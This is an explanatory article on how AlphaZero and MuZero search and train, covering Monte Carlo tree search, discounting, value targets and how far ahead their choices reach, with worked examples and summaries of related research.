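# How far ahead AlphaZero and MuZero plan: value targets, discounting and search depth

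## How AlphaZero and MuZero choose an action

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs from the company DeepMind. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), it started from random play, given only the rules, and reached superhuman strength at all three games within 24 hours. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), MuZero matched AlphaZero at these games without being given the rules. It also learned 57 video games for the Atari 2600 console and set new records for the mean and median score.

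AlphaZero and MuZero choose actions in nearly the same way. Before each move, they search some steps ahead and use a trained neural network to score the positions where the search stops.

### States, actions, rewards and values

The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program acts, observes the rewards that follow and adjusts its behaviour. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) defines the standard terms and maps them onto board games. A state is the situation the program faces, and an action is one of the choices it has there. In chess, the state is the position on the board and the actions are the legal moves. The Atari example is Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player steers a character through a maze, eating dots for points and avoiding ghosts. The state is the current condition of the maze and everything in it, and there are eight possible actions, one for each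 joystick direction.

A reward is a number the agent receives after an action. In chess, the reward is 0 after every move but the last, which gives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Ms. Pac-Man gives rewards throughout the game, as the player scores points.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards possibly weighted down:

return = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

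Here u₁ is the next reward, u₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward loses about two thirds of its weight over ten steps. Board games use γ = 1, so delay does not reduce a reward's weight and the return from any chess position is the result of the game.

A policy assigns a probability to each action in a state. The value of a state is the average return if play continues from it under a given policy. The same position can therefore have different values for a strong player and a weak one.

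AlphaZero uses a single neural network with two outputs, or heads. Given a position, the policy head returns a probability for every move, and the value head returns a number between −1 and +1 for the expected result. The heads are often called the policy network and the value network. In *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser (2020) likens the policy to a human player's first guess on glancing at the board. Either head could be used alone to choose a move, by taking the policy head's most probable move or the move that leads to the position the value head scores highest. The search combines both heads and plays better than either alone.

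### One simulation, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of possible futures. The root is the current position, every other node is a position that might arise, and each link is an action. The search grows the tree one simulation at a time. A simulation is one pass from the root down to a new node, called a leaf, and back up.

For every action, the tree stores three main numbers. The visit count N is how many simulations have taken that action, Q is the average score those simulations returned, and the prior P is the probability the policy network gave the action before any search.

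**Selection.** Starting at the root, the simulation takes at each node the action with the highest score under a formula that goes by the name pUCT:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

The total counts the visits to all the actions at that node. Q(a) favours actions that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. P(a) makes the bonus larger for actions to which the policy network gives a high probability. The square root makes it grow slowly as simulations pass through the node, and the division by 1 + N(a) makes it shrink each time the search takes that action. The factor c sets the strength of the bonus. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' version, c grows with the logarithm of the visits, but only from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

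Suppose a node has had 100 visits and the search measures Q on a scale from 0 to 1. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and an average of 0.60. Move B has a prior of 0.1, 4 visits and an average of 0.50, and the other moves score lower. The bonus is about 0.09 for A and 0.25 for B, so the totals are 0.69 and 0.75, and the next simulation goes to B even though B has the lower prior and the lower average. If B's average stays at 0.50, two more visits bring its total down to 0.68, and the search returns to A. If those visits had led to good positions, B's average would have risen and the search would have stayed with B. The prior therefore determines which moves the search tries first, and the averages matter more as visits accumulate.

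**Expansion.** The simulation ends when it reaches a position not yet in the tree. AlphaZero computes this position from the rules of the game and adds it as a new node. The new node's actions start with no visits and with priors from the policy network.

**Scoring.** The value network gives the new position, or leaf, a single number that estimates the game's result. Earlier Go programs scored a leaf by playing random moves from there to the end of the game, and "Monte Carlo" refers to these random playouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose search AlphaZero took over, dropped them. An AlphaZero simulation therefore stops at the leaf instead of playing the game out. If the leaf is a finished game, the search uses the true result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

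In the backup step, the search passes the score back along the path to the root. For each action on the path, it adds one to the visit count and sets Q to the average of all the scores passed back through that action. Because a good position for White is bad for Black, the search takes the score at each step from the perspective of the player to move.

Conventional chess programs such as Stockfish assume best play by both sides and carry a single leaf's score up to the root instead of averaging. In the AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better because errors in the network's scores tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas a search that assumes best play carries the largest error to the root.

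### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations are finished, AlphaZero chooses a move based on the visit counts at the root. In match play it chooses the move with the most visits. In training it usually picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its visit count, so that its games vary.

The search chooses a move by its visit count because the count is steadier than the average value. A move with two visits can have a high average because of one mistaken score from the value network, but a move collects hundreds of visits only if its average stays high while the search keeps testing it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues illustrate this in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the journal version of the AlphaZero paper, with a position from a game against Stockfish. They show the search tree at five stages, from a hundred simulations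 to a million. The search explored the pawn move c6, but AlphaZero eventually played a different pawn move, d5.

The program keeps the part of the tree below the chosen move, with all its counts, as the starting point for the next turn's search. It discards the rest of the tree.

### Training by self-play

The network begins with random weights, so its first priors and scores are useless. AlphaZero improves the network by repeatedly playing games against itself, running a search before every move for both sides. For each position it stores the search probabilities, which are the visit counts converted to a distribution over moves. When the game ends, it also stores a value target for each position, which is the number the value network should have predicted. AlphaZero's value target is the final result of the game.

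Training then adjusts the network in two ways at once. The policy head moves towards the search probabilities, and the value head moves towards the value target. For one position the quantity to minimise is

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

where z is the value target, v the network's value, π the search probabilities and p the network's move probabilities. The updated network plays the next games.

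The loop works because the search usually picks much stronger moves than the policy network alone. Silver and colleagues describe the loop in the AlphaGo Zero paper as a form of policy iteration, a classic procedure that alternates between improving a policy and evaluating it. The search improves the policy, and self-play games using the improved moves provide the evaluation. Once the network has learned to imitate the search, the next search starts from better priors and better scores. During self-play, the programs mix random noise into the priors at the root, so that any move may be tried, to keep the loop from settling too early on a few moves. The AlphaZero preprint reports 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for playing and 64 for training.

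### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to find the position that follows a move, list the legal moves, and recognise a finished game. MuZero replaces all three uses of the rules with a model that it learns from experience. The model consists of three functions.

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers that stands for the current situation. In Atari the observations are the last 32 screen images together with the last 32 actions.
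- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

MuZero begins a search by using h to produce the hidden state at the root. Each simulation then follows the stored hidden states down the tree by the pUCT rule, calls g once to create a new leaf and calls f once to score it. MuZero never reconstructs the screen or the board while it searches. Training doesn't require a hidden state to resemble the real situation, only to yield good predictions of the policy, the value and the reward. *MuZero*, DeepMind's summary by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), compares this to knowing that an umbrella keeps you dry, which is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops.

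MuZero trains the three functions together. It encodes the observations at one moment of stored play with h, then applies g five times in a row, feeding in the actions actually taken. The number of steps is called the unroll length K. At the start and after each step, training compares the predicted policy with the stored search probabilities and the predicted value with a value target. After each step, it also compares the predicted reward with the observed reward. In the board games, the value target is again the final result. In Atari, it combines observed rewards with a discounted estimate of the remaining rewards.

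MuZero checks move legality only at the root of the search tree, and the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in play. Inside the tree, the search does not treat the end of a game specially. A simulation can run past the end, and training teaches the network to keep predicting the same value there. AlphaZero's search uses the true result when a simulation reaches the end of a game, whereas MuZero's uses the value network's prediction even then.

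Rewards that arrive during play change the backup. If a simulation in Ms. Pac-Man goes three steps deep, the score that returns to the first action is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³v

where the r's are the rewards that the model predicts along the way and v is the value at the leaf. The search thus counts the points it expects within those three steps explicitly and leaves everything later to v. Atari scores also differ enormously in size. Schrittwieser notes that the most a program can score in an episode of Pong is 21, while in Atlantis the total can pass a million. A fixed bonus in the pUCT rule would swamp the averages in Pong and vanish in Atlantis. MuZero therefore rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree.

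### How much search each decision gets

AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move in training, which takes about 40 milliseconds in chess. In matches it searches under a time limit instead of a fixed simulation count, and it examined about 60,000 positions per second against Stockfish. MuZero uses 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, both in training and in its standard evaluations. It uses fewer in Atari because Atari games have at most 18 actions, compared with 362 in Go, and their policies are simpler. More simulations make MuZero stronger in both, but the gain is far larger in Go.

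In Atari games, MuZero searches on every fourth frame and repeats the chosen action until the next search. An episode lasts at most 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes, so it contains at most 27,000 decisions.

These numbers limit how far ahead the search can look. Each simulation adds one node, so 50 simulations can reach at most 50 decisions ahead, and only if they all extend the same line of play. That is 200 Atari frames, or a little over three seconds of a game that can last half an hour. Most leaves are much shallower, because the pUCT rule spreads simulations over several actions. In chess, a typical position has about 35 legal moves, so one move by each side can lead to over 1,200 positions, too many for 800 simulations to visit. The search can go deeper only by leaving most moves unexamined. Yet AlphaZero won one of its published games against Stockfish on move 117, so its early moves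 in that game must have contributed to a win far beyond any leaf in their search trees.

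## What it means for a choice to reach into the future

A search that stops after a few moves can still favour a move because of something that happens a hundred moves later. Whether it does depends on several lengths, which are easy to confuse because they are all counted in steps into the future. A step is one move by one player in chess and one decision in MuZero's Atari games, where each decision lasts four frames, or a fifteenth of a second.

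### Six lengths

- Search depth (D) is the number of steps between the current position and a leaf. Each simulation ends at its own leaf, so a single search contains many depths.
- Unroll length (K) is the number of steps over which training runs MuZero's model. AlphaZero has none.
- Bootstrap length (n) is the number of observed rewards in a value target before the program's own estimate takes over.
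- The discount horizon is 1/(1−γ). A stream of one point per step, continuing forever, has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−γ). When γ is close to 1, about 63% of that total comes from steps within the horizon and 37% from later ones. With γ = 1 the horizon is infinite.
- Episode length is the number of steps from the start of a game to its end.
- The effective planning horizon, or reach, is the longest delay at which a consequence can still change the action chosen.

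Search depth is a property of the search, K and n are training settings, the discount horizon follows from γ, and the game determines the episode length. The reach of a choice depends on these lengths and on the size of the rewards at stake. It isn't set directly, so it has no row in this table of MuZero's Atari values.

| Length | Decisions | Playing time |
|---|---|---|
| Unroll length K | 5 | 0.3 seconds |
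| Bootstrap length n | 10 | 0.7 seconds |
| Search depth D | varies, at most 50 | at most 3.3 seconds |
| Discount horizon (γ = 0.997) | 333 | 22 seconds |
| Episode length | at most 27,000 | at most 30 minutes |

Researchers sometimes mistake the number of steps MuZero's model is unrolled in training for a limit on its search depth. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) describe MuZero's search as running "up to a certain maximum horizon", which their appendix gives as five steps for Atari. Five is the unroll length. The search that Schrittwieser and colleagues describe has no depth limit, and their plot of the depths it reached marks the five trained steps as a separate line.

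In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) varied the cap on MuZero's search depth separately from K and n. They set the cap to infinity for the standard program. When the cap is finite, the search stops at that depth and returns the value network's estimate. The learned model also keeps working after K steps. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) ran MuZero's model forward for hundreds of steps in the Atari game Pong, and the errors in its values levelled off.

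The mistake does not weaken Wan and colleagues' argument, which is about stored value targets that go out of date when a reward changes. They also correctly state in the next sentence that MuZero scores leaves with its value function. But a reader who remembered only the five steps would conclude that MuZero ignores everything more than a third of a second ahead.

The term "effective planning horizon" is also confusing, because some authors use it for the discount horizon. *Reward Tweaking* (2020), for example, equates γ = 0.99 with an effective planning horizon of 100 steps. This usage has some basis in older tree searches. According to *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015), programmers who use UCT, an earlier form of Monte Carlo tree search, usually set its depth to 1/(1−γ), which makes the search depth equal to the discount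 horizon. But in MuZero's Atari player, the discount horizon is more than six times the greatest depth that 50 simulations could reach.

### How much a distant reward counts

A reward's delay is the number of steps from the current decision to the one that earns it. In a discounted return, a reward at delay T has weight γ^T, so a reward for the current action, at delay 0, has full weight.

For a path of D steps, the three-step score from the Ms. Pac-Man example becomes

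score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(D−1)·r_D + γ^D·v

Suppose that the leaf value v is exactly the discounted return from the leaf onwards:

v = r_(D+1) + γ·r_(D+2) + γ²·r_(D+3) + …

Multiplying this by γ^D gives γ^D·r_(D+1) + γ^(D+1)·r_(D+2) + …, which continues the first sum from the point where the search stopped. The score is then the full discounted return from the current position. A reward at delay T has weight γ^T whether it was counted by the search or the leaf value, so its weight doesn't depend on D.

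With γ = 0.997, for example, a reward at delay 20 has a weight of 0.94. A search 50 steps deep counts that reward directly. A search five steps deep does not reach it, but the leaf value includes it with weight 0.997¹⁵, and the search multiplies the leaf value by 0.997⁵, which again gives 0.94. The same holds when a search averages the scores of paths with different depths, because each score weights its rewards in the same way.

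If the leaf value is always zero, rewards at delays 0 to D−1 keep their weights and every later reward has zero weight. The search depth is a hard limit on what can affect the choice only in this case.

Real leaf values lie between these cases. If the value network gives weight w(j) to a reward j steps beyond a leaf at depth D, the search gives that reward a weight of γ^D·w(j). A network that included only the next 30 rewards would extend a five-step search to 35 steps. The network's training determines which rewards it includes, so the value targets affect the reach more than a few extra steps of search do.

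Changing the discount factor cannot imitate a cut-off. Discounting shrinks the weight on rewards by the same factor at every step and never brings it to zero, whereas a cut-off leaves the weight unchanged up to a certain step and then sets it to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), which models how far ahead pedestrians and drivers look, includes a proposition to this effect. Its planners all use γ = 0.99 but add up rewards over different depths, from 2 to 10 steps for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 on the highway, and use a learned value beyond that depth.

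*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, constructs a task that shows how much reward an agent can lose by cutting its search short. The agent faces a series of forks, each with a good path and a decoy. Neither path gives any reward for k steps. On step k+1 the good path gives the maximum reward and the decoy gives nothing, and then the two paths meet at the next fork. A search that looks k steps ahead and ignores any later reward scores both paths the same, so some other preference has to break the tie, and the proof assumes one that favours the decoy. In a task of 101 steps with k = 5, there is room for 16 forks, and the agent loses the maximum reward at each one. It would choose correctly every time if it searched one step deeper or had correct values at the leaves.

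Robot planners use leaf values for this reason. *CarlHOI* (2026) describes a planner for humanoid robots that imagines the results of nine possible commands over the next 1.5 seconds. A detour around a wall first takes the robot further from its goal, and the benefit may not appear within 1.5 seconds. The planner therefore sums the discounted rewards it predicts over that time and adds the discounted value of the imagined end state, averaged over five estimates. This is the formula above, apart from a factor for the chance that the task has already ended and a small bonus for keeping the current command.

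D cancels exactly only when the leaf values are exact. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a small test of a planner that also adds a learned value at the end of its horizon. In a simulated task where a vehicle must pass through gates, planning five steps ahead earned substantially more reward than planning one step ahead. If the learned value had been perfect, the two would have done equally well. Planning nine steps ahead did no better than planning five. This is only one task, but it illustrates that extra depth helps by correcting errors in the leaf values, and that the benefit can level off after a few steps.

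### Delaying a reward until the choice flips

The formula leads to a way to test a program's reach without knowing its internals. The program chooses between two actions, one that gives a small reward at once and one that gives a larger reward after T decisions. Everything else that follows must be the same for both, so that the other rewards cancel. We then increase T until the program switches to the small reward. The reach for that pair of rewards is the longest delay at which the program still chooses the larger reward.

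Take 1 point now against 10 points after T decisions, and a search that looks five steps deep.

With leaf values of zero, the search counts only rewards at delays 0 to 4. If the 10 points arrive at delay 4, they are worth 9.88 with γ = 0.997, so the search chooses them over the single point. If they arrive at delay 5, they count for nothing and the search chooses the single point. Its reach is four decisions, even if the later reward is a million points.

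With correct leaf values and γ = 0.997, the later reward wins as long as

10 × 0.997^T > 1, or T < ln 10 / (−ln 0.997) ≈ 766.4

The 10 points are worth 1.001 after a delay of 766 decisions and 0.998 after 767, so the reach is 766 decisions, or 51 seconds of play. That is about 150 times the depth of the search. Searching 50 steps deep instead of five would not change the reach.

With correct leaf values and γ = 1, the 10 points are worth 10 at any delay, so they always outweigh the alternative. Only the end of the episode limits how far ahead a reward can be and still affect the choice, as in chess, Go and shogi.

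The agent prefers a later reward R times as large as the immediate one only if the delay is shorter than ln R / (−ln γ), which is close to ln R times the discount horizon. The table gives the longest delay at which it still prefers the later reward, assuming correct leaf values.

| Size of the later reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.997 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the immediate one | 9 | 31 | no limit |
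| 2 times | 68 | 230 | no limit |
| 10 times | 229 | 766 | no limit |
| 100 times | 458 | 1,532 | no limit |

The discount horizon of 333 decisions is therefore a poor measure of the reach of MuZero's Atari player. For a reward slightly larger than the immediate one, the reach is less than a tenth of the discount horizon. For a reward 100 times as large as the immediate one, it is 1,532 decisions, which is more than four times the discount horizon but under 6% of the longest possible episode. Making the reward ten times larger again adds only 766 decisions.

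These figures are the limits set by the discount, and a real program may fall short of them. Because a value depends on the policy, the 10 points count in full only if the program's play beyond the leaf reliably collects them. If it collects them half the time, they count as 5 points, and the reach falls from 766 decisions to 535. The margin also shrinks as the delay grows. At a delay of 700 decisions, the later reward leads by only 0.22 points, so a small error in the leaf value can change the choice. With only 50 simulations, a strong prior from the policy network can also decide a close choice.

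The test varies the delay and holds γ fixed because the best choice can switch more than once as γ increases. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with small "fork" environments. In one, the left branch gives a modest reward soon and the right branch gives a much larger one later. The agent goes left when γ is below 0.5 and right when it is above. In another, the best choice is left for very small γ, right for intermediate γ and left again for very large γ. This can happen when a branch gives more than one reward. Suppose the left branch gives 1 immediately and 3.5 after two steps, and the right branch gives 4 after one step. The left branch is better when γ is below 0.37 or above 0.77, and the right branch is better in between. With a single later reward and a fixed γ below 1, a longer delay can only reduce the reward's weight, so the choice switches only once.

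### Planning horizons and inaccurate models

Jiang and colleagues use "planning horizon" differently, as a synonym for the guidance discount factor, which a planner uses to find a policy. The designer is free to choose this factor, whereas the evaluation discount factor is part of the problem and determines how good a policy really is. They study a planner whose model of the world is inaccurate because it comes from limited data.

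Their main result is that a guidance discount factor below the evaluation one can produce a better policy, even though the planner then undervalues later rewards that count towards its final score. The lower factor helps by reducing overfitting, where the planner picks a policy that suits accidents in its data. With a guidance discount factor of 0, the best policy is to take the highest immediate reward in every state, whatever the model predicts about the next state. As the factor rises, more policies could be the best one under some possible model. In a problem with ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 are candidates when the factor is close enough to 1. With more candidates, a planner with little data is more likely to choose a bad one.

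Jiang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the planning loss, which is how much worse the planner's policy is than the best policy. The limit is the sum of two terms. The first is the largest possible reward multiplied by the difference between the two discount horizons, and it shrinks as the guidance factor approaches the evaluation factor. The second reflects errors in the model, and it grows with the guidance factor and shrinks with more data. The limit is loose. With an evaluation factor of 0.99 and a guidance factor of 0.9, the first term alone is 90 times the largest reward, while no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward. But the limit correctly predicts that an intermediate guidance factor is usually best and that the best factor rises with the amount of data.

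In a test on 1,000 randomly generated problems with an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, the planner received between 5 and 50 short sequences of random play. The best guidance discount factor rose with the amount of data but on average stayed well below 0.99. Tree search gave a similar result in RockSample, a standard planning problem, where UCT's search depth was limited and the number of sampled futures varied from 5,000 to 100,000. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

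Later papers build on this result. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the set of candidate policies appears to grow gradually with the discount factor, so adjusting the factor is a practical way to control overfitting. *POMRL* (2022) defines the "optimal effective planning horizon" as 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor that minimises the planning loss.

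This optimal horizon is a recommendation for setting up a planner, given how poor its model is, whereas reach describes how a planner behaves once it has been set up. Lowering the guidance factor also shortens the reach. In the example of 1 point against 10, lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the reach from 229 decisions to 21. MuZero's model is learned and imperfect too, so the same trade-off may affect it. But the theorems assume a small set of states with a separate estimate for each state and action, so they do not give a best value of γ for a neural network playing Atari.

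### The effective horizon as a measure of difficulty

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use a similar name for a measure of how hard a task is to learn. They define it using a simple algorithm. To choose an action, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of k actions, follows each with m games of random play to the end of the episode, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A actions available at each step, this takes A^k × m = A^(k + log_A(m)) games per decision. The effective horizon is the smallest exponent, k + log_A(m), that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy.

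With three actions, for example, a task that needs one step of exhaustive search and nine random games per action has an effective horizon of 1 + log₃(9) = 3. The effective horizon is measured in steps of exhaustive search, but it can be a fraction because random games can replace some of those steps.

Three artificial tasks show how the effective horizon differs from reach. In the first, every correct action earns a reward at once, so the effective horizon is short and barely depends on the episode's length. In the second, the same rewards all arrive at the end of the episode. The effective horizon does not change, because the random games run to the end and include the delayed rewards. In the third, only one exact sequence of actions earns anything. Random play almost never finds it, so the effective horizon is roughly the whole episode.

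Laidlaw and colleagues compare their effective horizon with the "effective planning window", the number of steps a search must cover if it ignores all later rewards, as a search with leaf values of zero does. When all rewards arrive at the end, the window has to span the entire episode. The effective horizon was shorter than the window in 82% of 155 tasks from Atari and other standard benchmarks. It also better predicted how much experience PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that does no search, needed to solve a task (rank correlation of 0.81, versus 0.69 for the window).

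At a leaf, random games and AlphaZero's value network both account for rewards beyond the search. A choice can depend on distant rewards even when the effective horizon is short. In the task whose rewards all arrive at the end, one step of search scored by random games is enough to choose correctly, even though the rewards that decide the choice are a whole episode away.

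## AlphaZero's value target: the final result of the game

AlphaZero accounts for rewards beyond its search only through the value network's estimates at the leaves, so how far ahead it plans depends on what that network learns from the results of self-play games.

### The same label from the first move to the last

The value target for every position in a self-play game is the final result z (+1, 0 or −1) from the point of view of the player to move. If White gives checkmate on move 80, the players chose a move in 159 positions. The 80 with White to move get +1, and the 79 with Black to move get −1. The starting position gets the same +1 as the position one move before mate.

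Training reduces the squared error (z − v)², where z is the game's final result and v is the network's value. Games that pass through the same position can end differently, so no single v fits them all. The v with the smallest average squared error is the mean result. Suppose the player to move wins six of ten such games, draws three and loses one. Counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the mean is 0.5. The average squared error is 0.45 at v = 0.5, against 0.70 at v = 1. That 0.45 is the variance of the results, which training cannot remove.

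This target is not discounted, so a win 150 moves away counts as much as a win on the next move. It is not bootstrapped either, because the label contains no estimate by the value network. Errors in the network's middlegame values can affect the labels of opening positions only by changing the moves the program plays.

Two time-saving rules in AlphaGo Zero made small exceptions to training on the result of a finished game. The program resigned when its search value fell below a threshold, so a low estimate was recorded as a loss. To check this rule, Silver and colleagues had the program play 10% of its games to the end. They set the threshold so that it could have won fewer than 5% of the games it would have resigned. The program also stopped any game that reached 722 moves and scored the board as it stood.

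### Whose result the network predicts

Silver and colleagues define the value v as an estimate of the expected result z from position s, v ≈ E[z|s]. AlphaZero learns v from the results of games it plays against itself, so v estimates the average result if AlphaZero played both sides from s as it does in training. It does not estimate the result under perfect play or against a particular opponent.

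Many experts believe that chess is a draw under perfect play, which would make the true value of the starting position 0. If White wins more self-play games than Black, the network learns a positive value for White, which is correct because it is trained to predict the results of self-play. Similarly, a position with a forced win can keep a low value for as long as the program fails to find the win in self-play.

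The randomness of self-play, which the program drops in matches, also affects the labels. AlphaGo Zero sampled the first 30 moves of each self-play game in proportion to their visit counts, and noise made up a quarter of each prior at the root. Some of the moves chosen this way were mistakes, and a mistake on move 20 can also change the labels of moves 1 to 19.

Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers start from this mismatch in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*. They argue that the network learns values for a player who explores, although the finished program does not. More exploration in training moves the learned values further from the ones that apply in a match.

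### One noisy result per game

A game of 159 positions yields 159 different policy targets, one from each search, but only one independent result. If an even game is decided by a blunder at move 70, the loser's earlier positions all get the label −1, even though they were even. Averaging over other games corrects this, but slowly. When a win and a loss are equally likely, a single label has a standard deviation of 1, so it takes about 100 independent games to reduce the error of the average to 0.1. Using 100 positions from one game doesn't reduce the error in the same way, because they all share one result.

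*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the same problem. Wu built KataGo, an open-source Go program that follows AlphaZero's method with many changes to save computation. Its main training run produced 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, or about 57 positions per result. In a shorter run with 600 simulations for every move, the program finished so few games that the network overfitted badly, and Wu had to double the number of recent positions used to train it.

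More simulations per move improve the policy targets but leave less computation for finishing games. KataGo reduced this conflict by searching most moves quickly. On a quarter of its turns, it ran a full search of 600 simulations, later raised to 1,000. On the rest it ran only 100, later 200, and did not store those positions for training. The quick searches let it finish more games with the same computation, which gave it more results to train on. Without this change, the program needed 1.37 times as much computation to reach the same strength.

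KataGo also learns more from each result. A Go game is won on points, which depend on who owns each place on the board. KataGo's network learns to predict the final owner of every place and the final score difference, as well as the winner. According to Wu, ownership labels identify the part of the board that the network misjudged, which a loss alone does not. Removing these extra targets raised the computation needed by a factor of 1.65, the largest effect of any component Wu tested. The extra targets also describe the end of the game, so they require the network to predict as far ahead as the original target does.

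The benefit of quick searches may be specific to long games. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style chess program in two and a half days on a machine with eight graphics processors. Braun tried a similar mixture of searches, with 600 simulations on a quarter of the moves and 150 on the rest. The quick searches used 43% of the search effort on positions that mostly did not enter training, and Braun dropped the scheme. Chess games are shorter than Go games, averaging about 104 moves in this run, counting both players' moves, so game results are less scarce.

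### Labels from the search tree

A different remedy replaces the result with a value that the search has already computed. Willemsen and colleagues compare four targets:

| Target | Label for a position |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero | the final result of the self-play game |
| soft-Z | the average of all the scores in the search from that position |
| A0C | the average score of the most visited move in that search |
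| A0GB | the network's value at the leaf reached by following the most visited move at every step |

Soft-Z averages over many leaves, so it is the least noisy of the three search-based labels, but it includes moves that the search tried only for exploration. A0GB, short for "AlphaZero with greedy backups", leaves out all exploratory moves, but it depends on a single leaf, and the choices near that leaf are based on few visits. A0C falls between Soft-Z and A0GB.

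The first test is a corridor of eight squares. From each square the agent can step right or leave the corridor on either side. Leaving on one side ends the episode with a reward of 0, leaving on the other ends it with −1, and walking to the far end gives 0.1. The best policy is to step right every time. But suppose exploration sends the agent out on the bad side on just 2% of its steps. It then reaches the end 85% of the time, and the average return from the start is 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.065. An agent that explores this much does better by leaving immediately on the side with a reward of 0.

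Willemsen and colleagues trained one agent with each target on this task for 40,000 games, using 100 simulations per move and tables in place of a neural network. The agent trained on final results reached the last square 14 times in total, compared with 43 times for Soft-Z, 106 for A0C and 540 for A0GB. Only the A0GB agent learned to prefer the step to the right in every square.

The ranking was less clear in the board games. In Connect Four and in Breakthrough, a pawn-racing game here played on a 6×6 board, agents trained on any of the three search-based targets learned faster and finished stronger than agents trained on the final result, with only marginal differences among the three. This suggests that noise in the labels hurt AlphaZero more than exploratory mistakes did, because soft-Z removes much of the noise but still includes the effects of exploration. Willemsen and colleagues also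 offer this explanation, but add that limited tuning may have hidden real differences among the three targets.

Search-based labels also change how information about a distant result reaches the opening. Near the end of a game, the search tree contains finished positions, so their true results enter the labels. The network learns those labels, and searches from a few moves earlier then find the improved values at their leaves. Over many rounds of training, the information spreads back to the opening. With γ = 1 the result is not discounted along the way, but each round can add the network's errors. Connect Four lasts at most 42 moves, so it tests this process less severely than Go, where a game can last several hundred.

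Mixing the two kinds of label limits this risk. In Braun's program, the search value makes up at most 10% of the target and the result of the game makes up the rest. Braun credits the program's strength to the system as a whole and does not attribute a separate gain to the blend.

### Starting games from varied positions

Training can also produce more game results by playing shorter games. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, propose a version of AlphaZero named Go-Exploit, which keeps an archive of positions. It starts some self-play games from the normal starting position and the others from a position drawn at random from the archive. Depending on the variant, the archive holds positions from earlier games or positions that came up only during searches. Go-Exploit still plays each game to the end and labels its positions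 with the true result.

They compared four variants with AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go, with 30 training runs for each. The table gives the range across the four variants.

| | Connect Four | 9×9 Go |
|---|---|---|
| Games finished per training step, AlphaZero | 147 | 75 |
| Games finished per training step, Go-Exploit | over 323 | over 147 |
| Squared error of the values, AlphaZero | 0.196 | 0.293 |
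| Squared error of the values, Go-Exploit | 0.151–0.170 | 0.214–0.241 |
| Go-Exploit's score against AlphaZero after training | 59–64% | 64–67% |

Go-Exploit therefore trained on about twice as many independent results as AlphaZero and predicted results better, even in games from the normal starting position. All of AlphaZero's training games started there, but only some of Go-Exploit's did. Go-Exploit's lead in 9×9 Go was larger earlier in training, at 75–80% a third of the way through.

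The experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from the extra results. Go-Exploit also visits a wider variety of late-game positions, where AlphaZero explores little, and some variants use less random play. Trudeau and Bowling name all three differences as likely causes. The error figures also need some care, because each program predicted the results of its own games, and more consistent play is easier to predict. Braun applied the idea to chess, starting about half of the training games from archived positions.

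### A win in 10 moves and a win in 100

A target that gives every win the same score does not reward winning sooner. Suppose White has a won chess position and three candidate moves. Move A leads to checkmate on White's 10th move, counting the current one, and move B on the 100th. Counting both players' moves, these wins come 18 and 198 moves after the current one. Move C gives an 80% chance of checkmate on White's 10th move and a 20% chance of a draw. The table gives the value of each move under AlphaZero's γ = 1 and under 0.997, the discount factor that MuZero uses in Atari.

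| Move | γ = 1 | γ = 0.997 |
|---|---|---|
| A: certain win at delay 18 | 1 | 0.947 |
| B: certain win at delay 198 | 1 | 0.552 |
| C: 80% win at delay 18, otherwise a draw | 0.8 | 0.758 |

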